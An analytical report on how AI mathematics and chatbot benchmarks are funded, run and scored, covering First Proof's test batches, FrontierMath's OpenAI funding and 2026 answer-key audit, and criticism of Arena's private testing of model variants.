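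A problem's difficulty for people was a poor guide to its difficulty for the systems. Two systems solved Problem 6 almost flawlessly, though it came out of four to five months of serious work by two mathematicians. No system passed Problem 4, which had probably taken its author about two weeks, working on it a third of the time. Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of the editors, said the unsolved problems tended to be further from existing literature (Castelvecchi, 2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*).

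### Gifts from the companies under test

Model usage for all four systems cost about $9,100, and renting computers cost less than $35. Bringing experts together and paying them probably accounts for most of the expense of a test like this. Williams called grading an AI's proof "kind of a painful, thankless task" in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026).

*First Proof Second Batch* says that the organisers asked for unrestricted donations from companies whose systems they were considering for the test. Anthropic and OpenAI gave money, and funding from Google.org, Google's charitable arm, was pending. Because the donations were unrestricted, First Proof could set its own rules for spending them. The company money goes towards creating problems and assessing answers, including modest research funding for each referee, and none of it pays the editors or directors.

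The organisers asked foundations to fund tests of systems from academic teams. The project had grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and from the AI for Math Fund, which Renaissance Philanthropy runs with support from the trading firm XTX Markets. The foundation says it publishes full reports of its expenses.

These rules protect the grading well against favouritism towards one donor. A referee paid partly with OpenAI's money did not know which answers were OpenAI's, and two of the other three systems ran on the same OpenAI model. Entrants had agreed in advance to publication, so a lab could not suppress a bad result.

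Blind grading is less useful against a bias that would benefit all the donors. Every lab benefits if AI looks good at mathematics, and the referees knew that every answer came from an AI. A generous referee could have asked for minor revisions in a few cases that needed major ones. The public reports make such leniency easier to detect, and their tone is hardly generous, with referees complaining about missing citations, invented definitions and pages of trivial detail.

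Donors could more easily influence the decisions the editors make before the grading, when they choose the problems, rules and entrants and know who has given money. The companies don't pay the editors, but the project needs funds for every new batch, and a lab that dislikes a rule can stop giving. So far the rules show no sign of such pressure. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* that the organisers turned down offers to test labs' most advanced internal models, which would probably have scored higher. Anthropic donated without entering a model.

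On this evidence, the gifts are a modest risk. Labs that donate have no say over the problems and don't see the answers early, whereas OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to some of its problems and solutions. First Proof's arrangement resembles a fund that several labs pay into, except that each lab can withdraw at any time. Abouzaid and colleagues do not say how much each company gave. Publishing the amounts, and the share of the budget they cover, would show how much First Proof depends on each donor.

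### The models that stayed out

The public-models rule kept out Google's Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and OpenAI was the only large company to take part. Abouzaid and colleagues don't explain why Google and Anthropic didn't enter public models instead. Howlett reports only that OpenAI and the three academic groups were the ones that agreed to the stricter terms.

Williams defended the rule as a public service, since mathematicians need to know what the tools available to them can do. The rule also makes the test repeatable, because anyone with enough money can run the published code on the same models for as long as the companies offer them.

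The drawback was that the June results could not show how good AI had become at mathematics. The labs' own systems had already done far better than public models in the first batch. In May, while First Proof was preparing the second batch, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI later wrote in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) that the model was unreleased. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge mathematician who runs informal tests of his own, told Castelvecchi that he would have enjoyed seeing the labs' internal models tested "just to see where the actual frontier currently is".

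The organisers could have answered him by adding a separate category for unreleased models. In March, Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford had told Howlett that if a model was not public, First Proof would need to run it. The organisers could still run such models under the same rules and report their scores separately. Outsiders could not repeat the run, but they would learn whether a lab's lead came from its model or from its mathematicians.

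*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) lists four gaps in labs' own announcements that Terence Tao, one of the mathematicians behind the UCLA harness, pointed out in a 2026 lecture. Labs announce successes but not failures, often omit costs, and don't make clear how much people guided the work or how much of the solution was already in the literature. First Proof fixes its problems in advance and publishes all its failures and costs. It also uses unpublished problems, which makes it much less likely that part of a solution is already in the literature, although problem 2 was close to a published result.

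OpenAI has since filled some of these gaps. In October it released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% came with a complete proof that a computer could check. Once someone has confirmed that the formal statement matches the original problem, referees don't need to look for errors in such a proof. The proof doesn't show how much help the model had, however, and OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results.

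### The third batch

The June scores were out of date within four months. Between 2 and 5 October, First Proof tested five systems on ten new problems whose human proofs ran to as many as 12 pages. Every problem was solved by at least one system. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists the entrants and their models.

| System | Entered by | Main models | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
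| ProofCouncil | Academic team led by Tim Gehrunger | GPT-6 Astra Pro and GPT-6 Astra | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | Academic team led by Yuanjie Ren | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Team led by Zhengyang Zhang | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Costs also fell. First Proof (2026) reports costs of $1,888 for ProofCouncil and $36 for OpenAI's model. It also reports that both solved two more problems than in June. For ProofCouncil, this is correct only if its June total was seven, which means counting problem 6, for which it had submitted nothing.

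Even without that discrepancy, the two rounds are hard to compare. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in mathematics, warns against pooling them because both the problems and the scoring changed. A rise from five to seven on different sets of ten problems could easily be due to chance. The wider record of AI mathematics in 2026 is better evidence of fast progress.

The new scoring dealt with two weaknesses of the June round. Referees now marked correctness, exposition and attribution separately, so a single grade could no longer hide a proof's failure to credit its sources. Only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, against seven of ProofCouncil's. Marks ran from −1 to 1, and a solution needed an average of 0.5 for correctness to pass. An unanswered problem scored zero, so a wrong proof could now lose a system points as well as waste the referees' time.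 Anthropic's Siege declined five problems and solved three of the other five.

The entrants still chose their own set-ups. OpenAI ran its model at maximum reasoning effort, while Anthropic entered Claude Opus 5.5 at a lower setting. Another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.1, was also available, since ProofCouncil used it. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, ProofCouncil and MerLean had web search switched on, which implies that the other two entrants did not. Because the scores compare complete systems, they are a poor basis for ranking the labs' models.

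By October, two of the donors, Anthropic and OpenAI, had also entered systems in the test. Google.org supported the batch, but Google did not enter a system. DARPA, the US military's research agency, joined the two philanthropic funds as a backer, which should make the project less dependent on the labs.

Humanize was the first entrant to use an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run. Its answers cost about $2,000 to produce, and all of them contained major errors. Reviewers judged it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. First Proof concluded that open-weight systems are far behind in research mathematics. That may well be right, but one model in one harness is weak evidence, especially since faults in a harness spoiled part of Princeton's run in June. The organisers plan to test open-weight and closed systems separately in January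 2027 to find out how open-weight systems fail.

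## FrontierMath, a nonprofit's benchmark paid for by OpenAI

FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred hard mathematics problems that the nonprofit Epoch AI released in November 2024. OpenAI paid for it, owned the problems and could see most of the answers, but the public learned of its involvement only when it announced a record score. In 2026 Epoch AI found errors in 42% of the problems, which had made models look weaker than they were.

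### How the benchmark works

More than 60 mathematicians wrote the original problems. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level. In 2025, Epoch AI added Tier 4, which contains research-level problems that can take an expert weeks. Epoch AI has published 12 sample problems and keeps the rest private.

FrontierMath marks only the final answer, whereas First Proof's referees read whole proofs. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the model can run Python code as it works and use up to a million tokens per problem. It then submits a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number, and the harness checks that answer automatically. One sample problem, as Epoch AI first worded it, had the answer 281,718,171,540, so lucky guesses are unlikely.

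This makes marking easy, but a correct answer doesn't show that the model did the intended mathematics. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* describes solutions to two problems written by Jay Pantone. He found the solutions valid but noted that both used numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended. Keeping the problems secret also doesn't guarantee that their solutions are new. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that the model seems to have avoided much of the work on one problem by finding a 2011 preprint that the problem's author had never seen.

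### From the launch to the apology

FrontierMath was expensive to build. The investor Nat Friedman funded a pilot, and Epoch AI approached several possible funders before agreeing terms with OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to publicly disclose OpenAI's involvement. Epoch AI asked before the launch in November 2024 but received permission only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model, so it launched the benchmark without mentioning its main funder.

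At launch, the best models solved less than 2% of the problems. On 20 December OpenAI announced that o3 had solved 25.2%. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Epoch AI updated its paper the same day with a footnote thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". The footnote didn't mention that OpenAI owned the problems or had the answers.

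In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch AI complained on an online forum that the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's role. The mathematicians had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential, and most reportedly believed that only Epoch AI would use their work. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised and said the contract had kept Epoch AI from disclosing the funding earlier. "We should have pushed harder for the ability to be transparent," he wrote. He also said that OpenAI had made only a verbal agreement not to train its models on the problems.

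The story soon reached the business press. Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, quoted the AI critic Gary Marcus, who wanted OpenAI to say whether it had trained on the material directly or indirectly. OpenAI had not answered Meyer's question about this when the article came out, but Nat McAleese of OpenAI said on social media that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3 or its predecessor, o1.

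### What OpenAI owned and could see

Epoch AI then explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI had all the statements and solutions except the solutions to 50 problems, which Epoch AI would withhold as a holdout set. OpenAI also paid for the later expansion into Tier 4. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI has the solutions to 28 of Tier 4's 48 private problems, while Epoch AI withholds both the statements and the solutions of the other 20.

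| Part of the first version | Problems | Did OpenAI have the statements? | Did OpenAI have the solutions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3, main part | 250 | Yes | Yes |
| Tiers 1–3, holdout set | 50 | Yes | No |
| Tier 4, shared part | 28 | Yes | Yes |
| Tier 4, held-out part | 20 | No | No |
| Tier 4, public samples | 2 | Yes | Yes |

The holdout set was meant to let Epoch AI test OpenAI's models on problems whose solutions no lab had. If a model did much better on the shared problems than on equally hard held-out ones, OpenAI's access would be a likely explanation. But Epoch AI was still finishing the set in January 2025, so it could not have confirmed o3's score in December. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, said at the time that he believed OpenAI's figure but that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it tested o3 on the holdout set.

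The arrangement in Tier 4 is stronger because it withholds problem statements. A lab that has only the statement of a problem can still hire a mathematician to solve it or train its models on it. The Tier 4 arrangement prevents this, at least until Epoch AI tests a model and has to send the problem to the lab's servers.

Epoch AI kept the right to test any model on the commissioned problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else. OpenAI could therefore run the benchmark in-house whenever it liked, while its competitors could not.

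### Why the released o3 scored about 10%

OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, and Epoch AI published its own test results on 18 April. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that the model scored about 10%, against the 25% that OpenAI had announced. OpenAI's smaller o4-mini scored between 15% and 19%. Epoch AI published these results even though the o3 score was unflattering to OpenAI, its funder.

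The gap is too large to be due to chance, because a score of 10% on the 290 private problems in Epoch AI's test has a standard error of about 1.8 points. But the two tests differed in several ways.

One difference was the set of problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* says that OpenAI had used an earlier set of 180. A 25% score on that set is about 45 correct answers. If all 180 problems stayed in the later set and o3 failed every new one, it would still have scored about 16%. The change of problems could therefore explain some of the gap but probably not all of it.

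The models differed too. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* reports that OpenAI confirmed the public o3 was not the model ARC Prize had tested in December. OpenAI's harness may also have been more powerful than Epoch AI's and may have let the model compute for longer.

OpenAI had hinted at the effect of computing power in its announcement. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said o3 could pass 25% in "aggressive test-time compute settings". According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, OpenAI's December results also included a lower score that matched the one Epoch AI later found. A comment under *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* points out the same pattern for o3-mini. OpenAI gave one score of 10% or less and another of at least 25%, and Epoch AI's test of o3-mini on its high setting gave 11%.

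The lower score doesn't show that OpenAI cheated. A model that had memorised answers would need little computing power to recall them, so a large gain from extra computing power fits real problem-solving better. It is fairer to criticise OpenAI for promoting the higher figure even though the o3 it sold in April was not the system that had achieved it.

### Three separate complaints

Critics often combined three complaints about FrontierMath: Epoch AI had withheld information from the contributors, it had withheld information from the public, and OpenAI had the questions. The evidence supports all three, but the problems differ in who was responsible and how much harm they did.

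Epoch AI was mostly to blame for the failure to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. It conceded in its clarification that the agreement allowed it to tell them this, even if it couldn't publicly name OpenAI. It did not do so systematically, and many contributors did not know. This mattered because a mathematician might reasonably refuse to help a lab improve its models, or charge a rich company more than a nonprofit. The complaint holds whether or not OpenAI misused the problems.

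OpenAI shares responsibility for what the public was not told. Its contract let it decide when Epoch AI could disclose its involvement, and it gave permission just in time for its own announcement. For about six weeks, readers could reasonably assume that no lab had a special relationship with the benchmark. Epoch AI had agreed to that clause, though, and even after 20 December it did not explain who owned the problems until the contractor had complained. People who saw o3's score over Christmas could not have known that OpenAI had the answers to most of the problems.

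OpenAI's access to the problems is the hardest complaint to weigh. No other competitor had this access, and the test had a reputation for secrecy. However, labs routinely run public benchmarks whose answers are available to everyone, and a company that commissions a test can expect to use it. OpenAI could also have benefited without training on the problems, by scoring dozens of experimental models on FrontierMath and keeping the changes that helped. McAleese denied that this happened with o3, but outsiders cannot verify this.

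### Did OpenAI train on the problems?

Nobody has shown that OpenAI's access to FrontierMath problems inflated its models' scores. The best available evidence comes from comparing scores on problems that OpenAI could see with scores on problems that it couldn't. When Epoch AI tested GPT-5.2 Pro on Tier 4, the model solved 5 of the 28 shared problems (18%) and 10 of the 20 held-out ones (50%). GPT-5 Pro had earlier solved eight problems over two runs, five of them held out. Epoch AI concluded that the GPT-5.2 Pro result gave "no evidence of over-fitting", meaning no sign that the model was specially adapted to the problems OpenAI had.

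These results are strong evidence against large-scale memorisation but weaker evidence against a small advantage. If the two groups of problems were equally hard, a gap as large as GPT-5.2 Pro's in favour of the held-out group would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. The held-out problems were therefore probably easier or had fewer mistakes in their answers. Either difference could hide a modest benefit from access to the other problems.

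A better check would compare another lab's model on the same two groups of problems. Suppose a Google model scored 10% on the shared problems and 50% on the held-out ones. GPT-5.2 Pro's 18% on the shared problems would then look suspiciously high, although with only 28 problems the difference would be too small to prove anything.

The errors that Epoch AI found in 2026 offer another way to check whether a model was trained on the answers. A model that had memorised the old solutions might repeat their mistakes, including wrong numbers that no sound argument would produce. Several such matches would be strong evidence that it was trained on them. Epoch AI could run this check with little effort because it has the old answers and the records of its past runs.

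A written promise would also have been better than a verbal one, since a lab faces a greater legal risk if it breaks a written contract and a whistleblower reports it. But it would not have made training on the problems easier to detect. The more reliable protection is to withhold some of the problems from the funder, as Epoch AI later did with part of Tier 4.

### The 2026 audit

The answer key was a bigger problem for the scores than OpenAI's access. Epoch AI had known for some time that the key contained mistakes. Digital Applied (2026) reports that early human reviews found errors in about 1 in 20 problems, which Epoch AI compared to the error rates of other major benchmarks, such as the labelled image collection ImageNet. In March 2025 the foundation Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave Epoch AI $70,000 to improve FrontierMath.

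More errors emerged as models improved. While testing GPT-5.2 Pro in January 2026, Epoch AI found faults in two Tier 4 problems. In one, the program that checked the answers was wrong, so five models or settings had solved the problem without getting credit. The other problem was itself flawed, so Epoch AI corrected it and reran it on every model that had scored above 10%. Epoch AI also found that the wording of one public sample didn't match what its author had meant to ask, and that several models had correctly solved it as written.

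Epoch AI then reviewed the whole benchmark with the help of AI. On 11 May 2026 it announced in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that it believed most of the flags were valid. People then checked the problems before Epoch AI released version 2 on 12 June. The final count was higher than the first estimate:

| | Version 1 | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors | Version 2 |
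|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% | 338 |

The early reviewers had evidently missed most of the errors, which is understandable because a typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve and the hardest take much longer. A reviewer who finds the author's solution convincing can overlook a missing case that would be obvious to someone solving the problem independently. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical". A reader might forgive a small slip in a proof, but on FrontierMath a slip that changes the final number makes every correct answer count as wrong.

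Secrecy probably delayed the discovery too. Programmers outside the labs could examine SWE-bench's tasks and complain about them, but hardly anyone could examine FrontierMath's. An independent auditor would have needed OpenAI's written permission to see the commissioned questions and answers.

OpenAI took part in the clean-up. Epoch AI lists a "FrontierMath Data Audit" among its 2026 engagements with the company, without saying what OpenAI did or how much it paid. OpenAI was an obvious partner because it already had most of the solutions and had run two audits of coding benchmarks. It also had an interest in the outcome, since corrections tend to raise scores. But these corrections raised other labs' scores too, and an Anthropic model led the corrected benchmark on its first day. Publishing what OpenAI did and who made the final decision on each problem would settle most remaining doubts.

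AI-assisted reviews are also biased, because models are most likely to flag an answer when it differs from their own. If a model makes the same mistake as the author, the faulty answer may survive. The corrected key could then agree with AI models somewhat more often than it should, which would make scores slightly too high. Epoch AI could estimate this effect by having mathematicians solve a random sample of the problems that the AI did not flag.

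### What a faulty key does to the scores

If the answer key to a 300-problem benchmark is wrong for 100 problems, a perfect solver scores only 67%, and someone unaware of the errors would conclude that a third of the problems were too hard.

The errors also make models look closer in ability than they are. A model that can solve 90% of the problems would score 60% with this key, and one that can solve 60% would score 40%. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 20, so it takes more problems to tell which model is better. The models' ranking stays the same as long as the errors affect both equally.

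With the error rates Epoch AI found, a perfect solver would have scored about 57% on Tiers 1–3 of the original benchmark and 62% on Tier 4, assuming the solver lost a mark for every error. The real maximum scores may have been a little higher, because a solver can sometimes guess what a problem's author meant despite a mistake in the wording.

In May 2026 Google DeepMind reported in *AI co-mathematician* (2026) that its system of that name had solved 23 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, a record 48%. If errors in about 18 of the 48 prevented a correct answer from getting credit, the system solved about 77% of the remaining 30 or so.

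A month later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected Tier 4 and 87% on Tiers 1–3. Much of the difference between 48% in May and 88% in June comes from the corrections, so comparing the two scores directly would overstate the gain in ability. The test conditions also differed, because Google's system used its own tools and had no limit on tokens.

Epoch AI reports that scores rose across the board in version 2, while the rankings stayed similar. The original benchmark therefore ranked models reasonably well but understated their mathematical ability. This is a serious fault in a test meant to show how close AI had come to research mathematicians. Forecasters who used the scores to estimate when AI would reach a given level would have picked too late a date.

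The corrected benchmark may not be useful for long. Tier 4 has 41 problems, excluding the two public samples, and Claude Fable 5 scored 88%, failing only about five. At that level the standard error is about 5 points, so differences between the best models will usually be too small to measure.

### Who pays Epoch AI now

Epoch AI gets most of its money from donations. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists gifts of $70,000 or more, including $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026 for general support. Coefficient Giving has given $47.8 million since 2022, about 96% of the listed donations with a stated amount. Other donors include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also supports First Proof, and Jaan Tallinn.

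Epoch AI also works for labs, government agencies and investment firms. The list includes four of the labs whose models it tests:

| Lab | Listed work |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Developing FrontierMath (2024–25), data audit and a verifier for a newer benchmark (2026) |
| Google DeepMind | Joint report (2024–25), model evaluations (2025), test of the AI co-mathematician (2026) |
| xAI | Model evaluations (2025) |
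| Anthropic | Small pilot for a new benchmark (2024) |

Epoch AI names these labs as clients but doesn't say how much any of them paid, and it may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000. Readers therefore can't tell how much it depends on its clients. The donations suggest that it could manage without any one lab's business, but it could easily remove the doubt by publishing the totals.

Since the dispute, Epoch AI has promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to disclose both publicly. When choosing partners, it considers whether it will have full editorial independence over what it publishes, and it prefers projects with public results. It says it charges at least as much as industry consultants so that donors don't subsidise its clients.

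Epoch AI's later work suggests that it takes these rules seriously. It states on FrontierMath's pages that OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. When xAI paid for a test of Grok 4 and supplied free computing credits, Epoch AI disclosed both, signed no confidentiality agreement and published the result, only 2% on Tier 4. It also disclosed that technical errors had affected 8 of the 48 problems and that it had followed xAI's advice on the maximum length of a reply. Because it reported the errors, readers can allow for the possibility that Grok 4 would have scored higher without them.

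When Epoch AI tested Google's AI co-mathematician, Epoch's staff entered the problems and collected the answers themselves. The developers could not see the problems or watch the system work. A lab can pay for a test like this without gaining much influence over the score, although it still decides whether to ask for one.

Epoch AI also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, as part of a wider portfolio. It reasons that gains from these shares would give it more money when its work matters most. But the investments give it a small financial interest in good news about AI. Excluding the companies it tests would avoid the most direct conflict and keep much of the benefit.

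### Problems without an answer key

Epoch AI's newer mathematics tests give a funder less to see in advance. FrontierMath: Open Problems consists of questions that mathematicians have seriously tried and failed to answer, so there are no known solutions for a lab to buy access to. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that an editorial board reviews each proposal and accepts only problems whose solutions a computer can check. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, supported the pilot, and OpenAI is listed as a partner for the verifier. GPT-5.4 Pro solved none of the problems when Epoch AI tested it.

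FrontierMath Erdős uses 68 problems associated with Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AI systems with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the others solved none. The Lean version of a problem may still not match the original question, but Erdős's problems are public, so mathematicians outside Epoch AI can check for this without asking a funder's permission.

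## Arena, a public ranking that sells services to the labs it ranks

Arena is a website where people compare answers from two AI models without knowing which models wrote them. Their votes produce a public ranking, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google cite when they launch models. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started the site in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, and it later became LMArena and then Arena. Labs now pay the company that runs the site for private tests. Arena gets its money from sales and investors, while Epoch AI gets most of its money from donations.

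### From votes to ratings

A visitor types a prompt and sees two answers, labelled only "Model A" and "Model B". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that the visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one answer, calling it a tie, or rejecting both. Arena reveals the models' names only after the vote, so a model's reputation can't influence it. Arena chooses the models for each comparison, which it calls a battle.

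Counting wins would be unfair because some models face stronger opponents than others. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that also ranks players in sports and online games. It gives each model a strength, which is a positive number, and assumes that

chance that A beats B = strength of A ÷ (strength of A + strength of B)

A program then finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. *SciArena* (2025), which describes a similar site for scientific questions, follows Arena's method and counts half of all ties as wins for each side. Arena converts the strengths to a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players, on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. If the two ratings are R_A and R_B, the formula becomes

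chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) ÷ 400))

With a 20-point lead, the chance is 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−0.05)), or about 53%. A 100-point lead gives 64%. A model can therefore rank several places above another even though most users would hardly notice the difference.

The method can also compare models that voters have never compared directly. If A beats B in 60% of votes, its odds of winning are 1.5 to 1. If B beats C equally often, the odds of A beating C are 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25 to 1, which is a win rate of about 69%.

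Small leads take many votes to establish. If two models met only each other and nobody voted for a tie, it would take about 1,150 votes to clearly distinguish a 53% win rate from 50%. Arena now shows this uncertainty with a "rank spread", the best and worst ranks each model could hold within the margins of error.

One rating per model is still a simplification. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between two versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as the ratings implied. The paper attributes this to the versions giving such similar answers that voters judge them on the few details that differ. If the factor applies to the rating gap, a new version rated 50 points above the old one would win about 60% of their battles instead of 57%. Correcting for this barely changed the order of the ranking, so the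 correction matters mostly to a lab deciding whether to replace an old version.

### The best of 27 variants

In April 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) argued that Arena's rules favoured a handful of large labs. It combined data from several sources, covering 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Eight of the 13 authors worked for Cohere, a lab that competes in the ranking, or for its research arm. They disclosed this and explained that the study began when one of Cohere's models seemed to be getting fewer battles than its rivals. A competitor has a motive to find fault, so the most useful findings are those that Arena accepted or that other people can work out for themselves.

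The main complaint was about private testing. Arena lets labs test unreleased models under made-up names and publishes scores only for the models they release. A lab can therefore try many variants and release the one that scores best. To find out who was doing this, Singh and colleagues collected about 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who made them. They counted 27 variants from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Some attributions may be wrong, because models don't always identify their maker correctly.

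Picking the best of many variants inflates a score even if all the variants are equally good. Each rating comes from a limited number of votes, so some are too high by chance, and the lab picks the highest. If the ratings of equally good variants vary around their true value with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest of 10 ratings will be about 15 points too high on average, and the highest of 27 about 20 points too high.

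A standard deviation of 10 points is realistic. A model facing equally strong opponents would have roughly that after 1,200 votes, if none were ties. As a test, Cohere also entered the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, each with a 95% interval of about ±20 points, which implies a standard deviation of just over 10. Four other models ranked between them.

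LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the two intervals overlapped and that the difference was just noise. Both points are correct, but they don't answer the complaint, because a lab that can choose among its scores benefits from noise. Cohere also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models ranked between them. If the versions were equally good, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time, so at least part of it was probably real.

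LMArena had a better case against the paper's simulation. In one passage, testing 10 variants raises the best score by about 100 points, and in another, testing 20 raises it by about 50. These figures are inconsistent, because testing more variants can't produce a smaller gain under the same assumptions. LMArena pointed out that the size of the effect depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants would differ. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The simple calculation gives about 14 points for the same numbers, so the two sides are much closer on the effect of luck than their public argument suggested.

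### What fresh votes can correct

LMArena also argued that the bias soon disappears because people keep voting after a model's release. A rating based only on the new votes would be free of this bias, because the winning variant's luck in private testing doesn't affect them. If Arena combines the old and new votes, the bias shrinks more slowly. A 20-point advantage from 1,200 private votes would fall to 10 points after 1,200 new votes and to 5 points after 3,600.

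But a lab gets most of its publicity on launch day, when there are few or no fresh votes. A correction a few weeks later improves the ranking without changing what people read in the announcement.

Fresh votes also preserve any real difference between the variants. Suppose the true ratings of the 27 variants have a standard deviation of 10 points, and luck adds random error with the same standard deviation. The winner would then score about 28 points above the average variant, with half of that lead due to luck. Retesting the winner would reduce its lead to about 14 points.

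LMArena considers the real part a benefit, since its tests help labs find their best models. That is reasonable as long as the answers people vote for are also more useful. But voters may not notice a confident mistake, and Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, observes that bulleted lists and answers of a particular length tend to do well. Arena's users may not be typical either. Singh and colleagues note that the users lean towards software developers, and that one released set of 33,000 conversations had dozens of questions about *Star Trek* but none about Chaucer.

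In April 2025, Meta earned a high rank on Arena with a version of Llama 4 Maverick that was different from the one it released to the public. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the ranked version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, added the public version to the site and promised to tighten its rules. More votes for the customised version would have confirmed that people liked it, but Meta's customers still could not have downloaded it.

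Private testing may also make cheating easier, because Arena tells a lab when a private test starts and what the model is called. Singh and colleagues cite earlier research in which attackers worked out which model had written an answer and then voted for the one they wanted to promote. Arena does use bot detection and limit votes from each internet address. Singh and colleagues didn't look for such cheating and don't accuse any lab of it. According to *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026), rankings that use Bradley–Terry can be manipulated even if their organisers are impartial.

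### Who knew about private testing

Singh and colleagues called private testing an unstated policy for a few preferred labs. LMArena replied that it had published its rules in March 2024 and that any lab could submit as many variants as the site had room for. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, including vision models, and that this was two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI.

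Singh and colleagues found four private Cohere variants on the main site, which Cohere had entered to measure the effect of private testing. These are weak evidence of equal treatment, because Cohere had already learned about private testing by asking Arena in late 2024. They found no private variants from universities. University groups may not have known about the option, or they may have had few unreleased models to test. In either case, the rule mostly benefits labs that can afford to train many variants.

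Willison was disappointed that Arena's first replies on social media didn't address the selective reporting of scores. He asked for a footnote beside each leading model giving the number of variants the lab had tried and their scores. This would be useful even to readers who don't mind private testing, since 27 variants with similar scores would suggest a strong family of models, while one high score and 26 poor ones would suggest luck or tuning.

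### Battles as training data

Arena uses some models more often than others. In early 2025, OpenAI and Google each had a model that took part in up to 34% of a day's battles, while the highest daily share for Reka, a small start-up, was 3.3%. Over the whole study period, Google's models received an estimated 19.2% of the data and OpenAI's 20.4%.

LMArena said it showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. It also complained that the paper had put the share of open models at 8.8%, and said the true figure was 40.9%. The paper's 8.8% covered only fully open-source models and left out open-weight ones such as Llama, whose makers disclose less about how they built them. The paper estimated that the two groups together had 38.6% of the data, which is close to LMArena's figure.

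Extra battles make a model's rating more precise but don't raise it by themselves, and Arena reweights the votes to correct for unequal sampling. The extra battles help a lab by giving it more data, since a lab that hosts its own model sees every prompt that Arena's visitors send to the model. If another company hosts the model, the developer often has to rely on public data or ask Arena for 20% of the conversations and votes involving the model.

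Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January. A lab that has last month's prompts therefore already has some of this month's.

To measure how much this data helps, they trained three copies of a small Cohere model, varying only the share of Arena conversations in the training data. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts that Arena's team had selected, with GPT-4o as the judge.

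| Arena share of training data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

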